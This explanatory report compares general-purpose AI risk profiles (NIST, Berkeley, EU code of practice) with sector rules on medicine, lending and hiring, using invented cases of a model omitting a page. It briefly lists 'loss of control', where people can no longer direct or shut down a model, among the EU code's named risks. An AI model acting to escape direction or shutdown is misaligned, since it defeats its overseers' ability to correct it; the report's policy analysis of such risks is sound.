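# What sector-agnostic risk profiles for general-purpose AI models fail to capture

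## Models, products and decisions, and who regulates each

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Large language models, which produce text in response to text, are the best-known kind, and a single one may run a coding assistant, a hospital chatbot and a bank's loan desk at once. Governments deal with the risks in two ways. Some laws and guidance documents address the model itself, listing what can go wrong with it and what precautions its developer should take, however it is later used. Other rules, many of them older than language models, govern an activity such as treating patients, lending money or hiring staff. Regulators who apply those rules judge software by what it does to the patient, the borrower or the job applicant. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same technology.

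### The model, the product and the decision

Three layers lie between the training of a language model and its effect on a person. The first is the model itself, which a company called the provider develops and supplies to others. The provider knows how it trained the model and what its own tests showed. It can retrain the model, restrict what the model will answer, replace it with a new version or cut off a customer. It often knows very little about the people the model affects, because the only information it receives about their problems, if any, is text.

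A product maker is a company that builds a product for a particular use on someone else's model. It writes the standing instructions that accompany every request, chooses which documents the model can read, sets filters and thresholds, designs the interface and states what the product is for. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples from the product's field. The product maker can test the whole product on its intended task. It usually cannot inspect the original training data, and when the provider changes the model, the product may behave differently even though the product maker has changed nothing.

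The deployer is the organisation that uses the product to advise people or make decisions about them, such as a hospital, a bank deciding on loans or an employer choosing whom to interview. It cannot alter the model and can often alter little of the product. But it knows who applied and whom it turned away, and it decides whether a member of staff checks the output before it is used.

These distinctions seldom mattered for older decision software. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, compare language models with task-specific systems such as credit-scoring models. A task-specific system is built for one task, using past cases with known outcomes. Its developer often builds it with the organisation that will use it, so both can foresee most of the harm it might do. Testing is also fairly simple. For a credit-scoring model,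 the developer holds back some past loans, has the model predict which borrowers repaid, and compares the predictions with what happened. Another tester with the same data should get the same result.

Developers train a language model to predict words in text rather than to do a particular job, then score it on general abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between those scores and performance on a real job "often quite tenuous", partly because fine-tuning and different instructions can make the same model behave very differently. Even when a model scores well, most of the testing therefore still has to be done on the products and decisions that rely on it.

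These layers are roles, and one firm can fill several. A provider that sells its own chatbot is also making a product, and a large bank may build its own loan tool. Other firms host models for a fee or adapt them for resale. The Brussels think tank CERRE notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the EU's AI Act fixes in advance. The Act's terms also differ slightly from the ones used here. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, uses "provider" for both the developer of a model and the developer of a finished system, and calls a firm that integrates a model into a system a "downstream provider". In this report, a "product maker" is a downstream provider that builds on another company's model.

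### One false sentence in three products

Three invented cases, all using the same language model, show why the layers matter. In the first, a hospital's website offers a health company's chatbot that advises people about their symptoms. A woman describes her chest pain to it and uploads her medical records. In the second, a bank uses a product that reads a loan applicant's financial documents and recommends a decision, which the loan officer nearly always follows. In the third, an employer uses a product that reads the CVs of 400 applicants for one job and ranks the applicants, and the recruiter opens only the top 30 applications.

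Suppose that in all three products the model skips a page of a long document and produces the false sentence "There are no entries between 2019 and 2023."

The patient's missing page records a 2021 operation to open a narrowed artery in her heart. Without that page, the chatbot classes her chest pain as probably muscular and suggests seeing a doctor within the week. She may die that night. Her family can sue, but only a safeguard already in place could have helped her, such as a test of the chatbot on patients with her history or a fixed rule in the product that sends anyone with chest pain to emergency care.

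The borrower's missing page shows four years of repayments made on time. Without it, the bank refuses him or charges him more. He loses money and a few weeks, but he can get the decision and the record corrected if he finds out what went wrong. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, so a notice that mentions a gap in his credit history gives him something to contest.

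The page missing from the job applicant's CV describes the only previous job that fits the vacancy. She ranks 212th, so nobody opens her application, and she gets the standard rejection. She will probably never learn of the error. She loses one chance among many, but if the model skips pages more often in CVs translated from another language, people of some national origins will get fewer interviews at every employer that uses the product. No single rejected applicant could detect this, because it requires comparing how often each group gets through.

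To the provider, these are three instances of one error. The provider may well be the only company able to correct it at its source, which would improve all three products. But suppose the provider finds in testing that the model skips a page in one out of 500 long documents. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the documents are for. An employer might accept it if a recruiter also read a sample of the low-ranked applications, but a hospital could hardly accept it for patients with chest pain.

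It is also unclear who should pay for harm. Wang and colleagues point to the component parts doctrine in US product liability law. Under this doctrine, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, if the way it was integrated makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. Courts can apply this to a brake pad, which remains a distinct part once it is installed in a car. A fine-tuned model inside a chatbot is harder to separate from the rest of the product. The model may have been faulty, the health company may have fed it files longer than it could handle, or the hospital may have offered the chatbot for emergencies that the health company had excluded. A court would have to trace each modification and its connection to the harm, which would make cases long and expensive.

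### General profiles, sector rules and their legal force

A general profile sets out risks and recommended or required precautions for general-purpose models across all sectors. Examples are the Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A sector rule is a law, regulation or piece of supervisory guidance for one field, such as medicine, finance or employment.

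NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, separates "cross-sectoral" profiles, for models or applications that many sectors use, from "use-case" profiles, which apply the framework to a specific setting such as hiring. NIST therefore never expected a general document to be sufficient. It left the writing of use-case profiles open and prescribed no template for them. NIST is now revising the framework.

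Wang and colleagues doubt that regulating models themselves can accomplish much. The uses of a language model have no common purpose, so a rule that covers them all must leave out the details that make any one use dangerous. Such a rule has to rely mostly on technical features, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and they call the result "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The three cases support this view, since nothing measurable in the model distinguishes the danger to the patient from the job applicant's lost interview. But in all three, an organisation can check the model's output before it causes harm, and that organisation is already accountable to someone. When a model helps a stranger to make a biological weapon, no hospital or bank is there to check the output. Wang and colleagues accept regulation of the technology itself as a last resort, provided that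 rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

Dangers of that kind also dominate some of the most prominent work on general-purpose models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, and is meant to complement other assessments of those subjects. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the job applicant's problem, and much of the borrower's, outside the review.

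Rules also differ in what happens to a firm that ignores them. A company that ignores a voluntary framework such as NIST's breaks no law by doing so, although a customer's contract may require the company to follow it. Supervisory guidance explains how a regulator reads the law and what its staff will look for. It is not law either, but a firm that disregards it can expect hard questions from officials who can examine or fine it. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models work in roughly this way. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that they are non-binding but will still guide enforcement. A firm that breaks binding law faces penalties or claims from people it has injured.

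The EU's code of practice does not fit cleanly under any of these headings, because signing it is voluntary but the underlying duties are binding. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor an official European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management initiatives for general-purpose AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

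### Two tracks in the EU

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates models and their uses separately. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, keep technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model. The Act waives these last two duties for free, open-source models with public weights, unless they are among the most capable. It treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale harm arising from such models (in finance the phrase means a threat to the financial system as a whole). Their providers must therefore also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. For uses, the Act places its heaviest product duties on high-risk systems,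 those in listed categories such as hiring and credit scoring. These duties include risk assessment, good data, activity logs, documentation, clear information for the deployer, human oversight and accuracy, according to the Commission. The model duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. After a postponement in July 2026, the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

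The bank's product and the employer's product clearly belong on the use track. *Annex III* of the Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness and systems that "analyse and filter job applications". In an example from the European Commission, a public employment agency's system that ranks candidates for vacancies cannot use the Act's exceptions because the ranking directly affects which candidates the agency refers to employers. The chest-pain chatbot is harder to place. Annex III includes systems for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, and a chatbot may also count as part of a product that EU safety law already covers. Its classification depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims in instructions, advertising and technical documents. In all three cases, the high-risk label applies to the system, and the language model inside it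 stays on the model track.

Firms can move between roles, some without noticing. Under *Article 25*, an employer that uses an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants has changed its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The threshold for becoming the provider of a *model* is much higher, and few product makers will come near it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computing power of the original training.

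### Existing regulators and state laws in the US

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that establishes broad authority over the development or use of AI. Federal agencies have mostly used their existing powers and sought voluntary commitments from industry. The medical device regulator therefore oversees the chatbot only if it is a medical device, while bank supervisors and credit law cover the loan, and employment discrimination law covers the ranking. States have filled some of the gaps. ABC17 News reported in March 2026 that some had passed laws against deceptive deepfakes and discrimination in hiring.

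The White House wants to keep AI regulation focused on sectors. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. It also recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while leaving states free to enforce general laws against fraud and to protect consumers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the framework creates no legal obligations by itself. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House proposal in June included a three-year override of state AI laws.

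One of the White House's recommendations is that states should not penalise AI developers when a third party breaks the law with their models. If Congress agreed, a state could still pursue the employer whose ranking unlawfully shut out one group of applicants, but it could not penalise the provider for the employer's breach. Wang and colleagues would see some sense in this, because liability usually depends on what a firm could foresee, and people don't sue telephone makers over crimes planned by phone. But they do not exempt providers from liability altogether, because providers are few and powerful and keep control of the systems they release.

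That disagreement is about who should have which duties. Under any division, a hospital and a model provider will each depend on information from the other, because the hospital cannot answer for training data it has never seen and the provider cannot check advice to patients it knows nothing about. How many duties there are to divide depends on what the general profiles miss that a patient, a borrower or a job applicant needs, and on where they make firms repeat work that sector rules already require.

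## What the general risk profiles ask for and what they leave open

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, covers the widest range of harms and readers among the general profiles. NIST wrote it for any organisation that develops or uses generative AI, so the same document applies to a model provider and to a clinic with a chatbot on its website. NIST published it in July 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the 2024 text still appears to be current, even as NIST revises the wider framework it accompanies.

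### NIST's twelve risks and four functions

The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False output presented with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, encouragement of self-harm or crime |
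| Data privacy | Leaks, misuse or inference of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, needless distrust of it, emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation |
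| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes sexual images of children and non-consensual images of adults |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted parts from other suppliers |

This list of risks covers the bank's and the employer's cases quite well. The false sentence about the missing page is a confabulation. If the error is more common in translated CVs, that is bias. The loan officer's habit of accepting the recommendation falls under human-AI configuration, and the question of which firm's component failed falls under value chain.

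NIST included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence in 2024, and parts of the list are now dated. The entry on weapons cites research in which language models gave would-be attackers "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". The models studied were from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable.

The profile groups its suggested actions under the four functions of NIST's framework and tags each action with the risks it addresses. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies and who is responsible for what. One govern action begins "Devise a plan to halt development or deployment of a GAI system" ("GAI" is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). *Map* means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, and one of its actions begins "Re-evaluate risks when adapting GAI models to new domains". *Measure* means testing, and one of its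 actions is to avoid judging a system by "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". *Manage* means deciding what to do about the results, which can include switching the system off. Under this function, organisations should also "evaluate user reported problematic content and integrate feedback into system updates".

Many of the actions concern content provenance, meaning records of where a text or image came from. Provenance matters a great deal for deepfakes but hardly at all for loan decisions. It gets so much attention because the working group that advised NIST confined itself to governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

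### Confabulation in the loan file

NIST's definition of confabulation includes output that contradicts the material the model received. The statement "There are no entries between 2019 and 2023" qualifies because the borrower's file contains entries from that period.

Eighteen of the suggested actions carry the confabulation tag, and a bank that took them seriously would do a fair amount of useful work. Before buying the product, it would check the vendor's claims with sound methods and try the product in realistic conditions. It would set minimum performance thresholds and refuse to launch a product that fell short of them. After launch it would monitor for false output, log errors and near misses, and "decommission or retrain" any model that strayed outside its limits. (A bank usually cannot retrain another company's model, so in practice it could complain or stop using the product.)

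Whether all this would catch the skipped page depends on how the bank tests. One recommended action is to verify the sources and citations in a system's output. That would expose an invented reference but not a skipped page, because a reviewer who follows the citations opens only the pages the product cited. A better test would use loan files whose contents the bank already knows and compare each summary with the whole file. NIST does recommend comparing output with "known ground truth data", but tags that action only under information integrity, which the profile describes largely in terms of misinformation and disinformation. A bank that filtered the list for confabulation would miss that action.

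Suppose the bank runs the better test anyway and finds that the product skips a page in one file out of 500. The profile contains no figure to compare this with. NIST recommends that organisations have thresholds but doesn't propose any, and one of the manage actions leaves the question to "organizational risk tolerance", here the bank's own. When the bank wrongly refuses a borrower, it loses the profit on one loan. It will take the harm to the borrower into account only if the law requires it to or it feels morally obliged to.

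The profile also doesn't specify who makes the decision. Most groups of actions end with a list of relevant tasks, such as "AI Deployment" or "Governance and Oversight", and NIST expects each organisation to work out which actions apply to it. One recommended action is to share test results with whoever has "system release approval authority". That could be someone at the provider, the product maker or the bank, and each of the three could reasonably conclude that another was responsible for testing the product on long loan files.

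NIST foresaw the problem with the loan officer. It describes automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems, and notes that this can make both confabulation and bias more harmful. It also recommends recording when staff override a system. At this bank the record would be nearly empty, which should be a cause for concern. In the same action, NIST recommends checking whether the overrides relate to content provenance, but the action doesn't cover what to do when there are hardly any overrides.

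### Bias in the CV ranking

The actions on bias are more specific. NIST notes that a language model may perform less well in some dialects and in languages other than English, which is close to the job applicant's problem. It recommends measuring performance across demographic groups. It also recommends applying standard fairness metrics, such as demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, to the outcomes of business processes that produce a category or a number.

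These metrics can give different results. Suppose that 100 of the 400 applicants sent translated CVs, which the employer treats as a rough proxy for national origin, and that the recruiter opens 3 of those applications and 27 of the other 300. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that gets through, here 3% and 9%. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified applicants only. If 5 people in the first group and 45 in the second were qualified, and the recruiter opened only qualified people's applications, the rates are 3 out of 5 and 27 out of 45, both 60%. Equalized odds also compares the rates for unqualified applicants, which are zero in both groups, so the ranking satisfies that metric too. NIST recommends the metrics "where appropriate" but does not rank them or indicate how large a gap is acceptable, so an employer could pick the one that makes it look best.

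Two of the three metrics also depend on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the employer relied on the model's own summaries of the CVs, the woman whose only relevant job was on the skipped page counts as unqualified, and the error doesn't show up in either metric.

NIST notes in a footnote to the profile that calling a disparity between groups harmful requires a baseline, and that people disagree about which baseline is right. It avoids the dispute by choosing examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system. That is sensible for a list of examples, but it gives little help to an employer whose human recruiters used to overlook the same people the AI system does. The rejected applicant's complaint is about how she fared against the other 399 applicants, whatever the employer did before.

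NIST's profile warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so fail in the same way at the same time. A check on a single employer would miss this risk. Someone whom one recruiter overlooks can normally apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every recruiter's product skips the same page.

The profile contains very little for the borrower and the job applicant. One heading taken from the wider framework calls for processes that let end users and affected communities "report problems and appeal system outcomes". The five actions under it cover impact assessments, user studies, tests for bias and stereotypes, training materials and feedback on content provenance, but none sets up an appeal. Elsewhere NIST recommends setting aside time and resources for "recourse processes" when developing a system, and writing feedback policies for users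 that include "any mechanisms for recourse". An organisation with no such mechanisms could still comply with the second recommendation. The users of these two products are also the loan officer and the recruiter, not the borrower or the applicant, who most need to know that a page went missing.

### The Berkeley profile

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), a group at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* for a narrower readership. It mainly addresses developers of large, state-of-the-art models, and secondarily evaluators, regulators and companies that build on those models. The profile adapts NIST's framework and an international risk management standard to the developers' problems, and draws some actions from NIST's own Generative AI Profile.

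Because Barrett and colleagues know who their reader is, they can give firmer advice, and they mark some steps as a minimum. A developer should set thresholds for unacceptable risk, identify foreseeable uses and misuses, and have testers attack the model to find dangerous capabilities (red-teaming). It should track serious risks even when nobody can yet measure them. It should also reduce risk through measures such as independent audits and staged release, and report its findings to the firms and people downstream. It should revisit all of these steps at every major decision on whether to proceed with a model.

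One of the minimum steps covers how to divide risk management tasks among firms in the supply chain, which NIST's profile leaves to each organisation. Under this step, a firm should take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or much more than others in the chain. The provider would therefore measure how often its model skips pages in long documents, and the employer would track which applicants get through. The principle works less well for a product maker between them, which may know something about both tasks without being the best placed to do either.

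The profile also treats "correlated bias and discrimination" and "correlated robustness failures" as possible sources of severe harm, because one flaw in a model can recur in every product that relies on it. A provider following this advice would have reason to look for skipped pages, even though the harm to any one job applicant is small. But it still would not learn what rate of skipped pages is tolerable in a hospital, because the profile calls for thresholds and leaves developers to set them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the profile does not contain all the guidance that particular industries may need.

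They also tested draft guidance retrospectively on real models, and for the current version they published the results as a separate document covering newer models. Such tests help find advice that nobody could follow or that an outsider could not check. They are much weaker evidence that the advice works, because the developers had already made their decisions and nobody can observe what they would have done with the profile.

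Version 1.1, from January 2025, seems to be the latest edition of the general profile. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the Berkeley centre added a 67-page companion in February 2026 on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with some independence. The companion extends the guidance to a new kind of system, but not to a particular sector.

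### From identifying a risk to accepting it under the EU code

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the most definite procedure of the three documents. It applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, while the code's other two chapters cover documentation and copyright. Under the safety chapter, signatories work through four steps.

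They begin by identifying risks, and do so in two ways. First, they draw up a list of risks that might be systemic, starting from broad types. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, summarises these as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society's well-being, with examples such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes. Second, whatever that exercise produces, signatories must consider four risks that the chapter names:

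- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

In the second step, analysis, the provider gathers outside evidence on each risk, evaluates the model, works out how the harm could come about and estimates how likely and severe it is. It also monitors the model after release. In the third step, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework. These criteria include risk tiers, defined mainly by a model's capabilities, and the framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require. If a risk is unacceptable, the fourth step is to add safeguards and start again from identification. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown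 University, notes that the cycle continues until every identified risk reaches an acceptable level.

A provider must complete the whole process at least once before putting a model on the market, and it reports to the Commission's AI Office on what it did. The provider also gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, which it reassesses at least once a year.

This is stricter than anything in NIST's profile. The provider makes the decision and has to write down its criteria, which a regulator can read. But the provider still chooses the criteria, and they apply to large-scale harm from a model. A skipped page in a loan file comes under none of the four named risks. Discrimination in hiring could in principle count as a risk to fundamental rights, and the chapter's preamble expects providers to consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software others will build the model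 into. The provider would then have to judge the discrimination widespread enough to be systemic, and employers hold the best evidence of that, the record of who got interviews. Even then, the process ends in a decision about releasing or changing a model, and the rejected applicant would not hear of it.

The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

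### Whether better drafting would help

If Wang and colleagues are right, redrafting could not turn a document about models into an adequate guide to loans and hiring. Their argument starts from older, task-specific systems, such as software that scores borrowers, screens tenants or ranks job applicants. These systems all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about fairness, transparency and accountability in each field, and legislators can write one set of rules for all of them. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems did roughly that.

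A language model has no such common function. People use the same model to write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. The risks are, respectively, unsuitable material, breaches of client confidentiality and security flaws, and no single regulatory objective connects them. Their verdict on rules about models is therefore "broad but shallow", because such rules rely on technical features that are poor indicators of harm. A threshold for computing power misses a cheap bot that spreads misinformation and catches a harmless climate model. Firms can also design around technical definitions. When EU law on genetically modified crops singled out one laboratory technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry equal or greater risks.

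The argument applies more strongly to the EU code than to NIST's profile. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes a threshold of computing power, so the code's safety chapter has the same weakness. NIST's profile has no such threshold, but it is shallow in a different way because it describes good procedure and leaves almost every substantive choice to the reader.

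The argument also leaves plenty of room for rules that cross sectors, because Wang and colleagues object to making the model the target of regulation. They accept that decisions about people, such as a bank's loan recommendation or an employer's ranking of applicants, raise the familiar concerns even when a language model produces them. A rule could be broad without being shallow if it entitled every rejected applicant to a reason, whatever the sector or technology.

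Defenders of the general profiles have two good replies. One is that some dangers, such as a model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack, belong to no sector, and a provider that declines to give that help protects everyone at once. Wang and colleagues accept model-level rules for such dangers as a last resort, but would not rely on the model alone. Someone making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can screen the suppliers and license the laboratories. AI may weaken some of those barriers, for instance by finding a route that uses uncontrolled ingredients, so Wang and colleagues want regulators to check which barriers still hold. That seems right for biology, but the case for acting at the model is stronger for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory or controlled material and so can be stopped at fewer points.

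The other reply is that the profile shouldn't be faulted for lacking, say, an error rate for loan files, because NIST left such details to others. NIST does expect organisations to tailor the actions to their own uses and to follow the law that applies to them, and the US Treasury has since promoted a version of the NIST framework adapted to finance. But because the profile is voluntary, the firm whose conduct is in question is usually the one that adapts it. The action on legal compliance also gives a lender or an employer little to start from, since it mentions data privacy, copyright and intellectual property law but not the laws on credit or employment.

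### Counting federal documents sector by sector

If US authorities were adapting the general risk profiles to particular sectors, we would expect federal documents on AI to cover finance and medicine in some detail. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They used 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document's coverage of 14 sectors and 24 risks as no mention, a brief mention, or "good coverage". For a sector, good coverage typically means several sentences on specific measures or obligations. Hung and colleagues then compared these scores with a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 over three anonymous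 rounds.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 93 (13.6%) | 36 | 38.7% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (24.9%) | 67 | 39.4% |
| Public administration | 392 (57.3%) | 269 | 68.6% |
| National security | 415 (60.7%) | 282 | 68.0% |

The experts, however, gave finance a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") for 17 of the 24 risks, and also rated health care as highly vulnerable.

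To measure the mismatch, Hung and colleagues rescale each vulnerability rating *v* to run from 0 to 1, as (*v* − 1)/4, then subtract the sector's share of the documents on that risk. For fraud, finance has a rating of 5, which becomes 1, and appears in 20% of the documents that mention the risk, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. For each sector, they square the 24 gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives extra weight to large gaps. By this measure, finance has the largest mismatch of any sector.

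A second version also accounts for detail. It replaces the sector's share with the geometric mean of that share and a depth score, 0.1 + 0.9*d*, where *d* is the proportion of the relevant documents with good coverage. If *d* for finance and fraud were 0.4, the depth score would be 0.46, the geometric mean about 0.30 and the gap about 0.70. Finance and health care have the two largest mismatches in this version, but health care swaps places with national security if the constant 0.1 is halved.

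I would be wrong to read these scores as measurements of missing protection.

Finance would score zero on fraud only if every federal document that mentions fraud also mentioned finance, so the scoring method makes nearly all the gaps positive. Hung and colleagues therefore present the results as a relative ranking. The counts also give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. A language model produced the coverage scores, and the underlying project had compared it with human reviewers on only six documents.

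The study's most important limit is its choice of documents. Its database covers texts that deal directly with AI and typically leaves out general laws, even where those laws govern what an AI system does. A statute that obliges lenders to explain a refusal, or that forbids discrimination in hiring, would normally not count unless it addressed AI. The database also leaves out state law. The low numbers for finance and health care could therefore mean that older laws already cover much of the use of AI there, and Hung and colleagues note that both sectors are heavily regulated. They could also mean that regulators have neglected AI. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the older laws.

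It is even less useful on hiring, which takes place in every sector and is not one of the 14 sectors. The nearest category is management, administrative and support services, which includes personnel services. Of the 684 documents, 36 mention this category, and none gives it good coverage.

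## When a language model counts as a medical device and how it is tested

A count of AI documents would miss older laws such as medical device law. Congress wrote the core of the US version decades before language models existed. The law classifies software by its intended use, not by what it can do, so software is a device if its maker presents it as a way to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then has authority over it, whether or not it uses AI.

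The woman with chest pain could type her question into the chatbot on the hospital's website or into a general chatbot on her phone. If both run on the same model, she may get the same answer, based on the same false sentence about her records. The FDA can regulate the hospital's chatbot because the health company built it to advise people about their symptoms. The developer of the general chatbot offers it for writing, coding and conversation, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots of this kind fall outside the FDA's purview. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA staff briefing for the agency's outside advisers, had already noted that the models underneath such products are not generally intended for use as devices.

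It is reasonable to judge a product by its stated purpose, because a maker can test software for a job it has chosen, but nobody can test a chatbot for every question a person might ask. However, the rule also gives companies a reason to be vague about that purpose. A company takes on the duties of a device maker if it tests its chatbot on medical emergencies and advertises the results, but it can avoid those duties by not mentioning medicine, even if just as many sick people use the product.

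Some patient advocates and researchers want broader FDA oversight. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not anyone markets them for health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. A test based on the maker's claims is hard to apply to these chatbots, because the claim appears in the model's output and the maker may never have made it.

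Intended use is also harder to define for a chatbot than for older software. A program that measures tumours on one kind of scan does nothing else, whereas a chatbot will attempt an answer in any branch of medicine. FDA staff warned in 2024 that this makes it difficult to confirm the limits of a product's intended use, and therefore to decide how risky it is. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to look at realistic outputs and conversations, as well as their own claims, when they work out whether they are making a device.

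### Software that US law leaves out

Even some health-related software is not a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for running a health care facility, keeping patient records, storing or displaying certain data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. The FDA also declines to enforce the rules against some low-risk products that may be devices. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), it often does this for general wellness or self-management software, such as weight logs and medication reminders. In 2024, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

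The exclusion that matters most for language models covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional decide what to do for a patient. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the criteria software must meet to qualify, including displaying medical information about a patient, giving recommendations to a health care professional, and letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations.

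The FDA updated its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software is meant to support a professional's judgment or to replace or direct it. The Congressional Research Service describes the update as one of several steps in a "somewhat deregulatory" direction.

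This exclusion does not cover the hospital's chatbot, because the chatbot advises patients. Suppose the health company also sold doctors a version that summarised a patient's records and suggested a diagnosis. If it linked each suggestion to the pages that supported it, the company could argue that the doctor was able to review the basis for each one. The doctor could use the links to notice that the model had misread a page, but not that it was wrong to say "There are no entries between 2019 and 2023", because that sentence has no page to link to. To catch that error, she would have to read the whole record, which the hospital bought the product to save her from doing.

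In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether instructions can keep a model from acting as a regulated medical device. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device and told the models to stay within them. Both models complied in preventive care scenarios, but in emergencies they often gave specific, urgent direction of the kind that the FDA's guidance at the time treated as a device function, because there is too little time in an emergency to check the reasoning.

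Those models are now old, and newer ones may follow such an instruction more reliably, but it is not obvious that they should. If someone has stopped breathing, a model that follows its instructions and gives only general information does not give the patient the help they need. A product maker that wants to avoid medical device regulation would do better to keep its product out of emergencies altogether, for example with a fixed rule that intercepts certain symptoms before the model answers. The hospital's chatbot is meant to advise people about symptoms, so such a rule is a useful safeguard but does not change whether the chatbot counts as a medical device.

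### The European and British tests

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also classes software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Regulators look for that intention in labels, instructions and advertising. However, the EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for recommendations that a professional can review, so the version of the chatbot for doctors, which might go unregulated in the US, would normally be a device in Europe.

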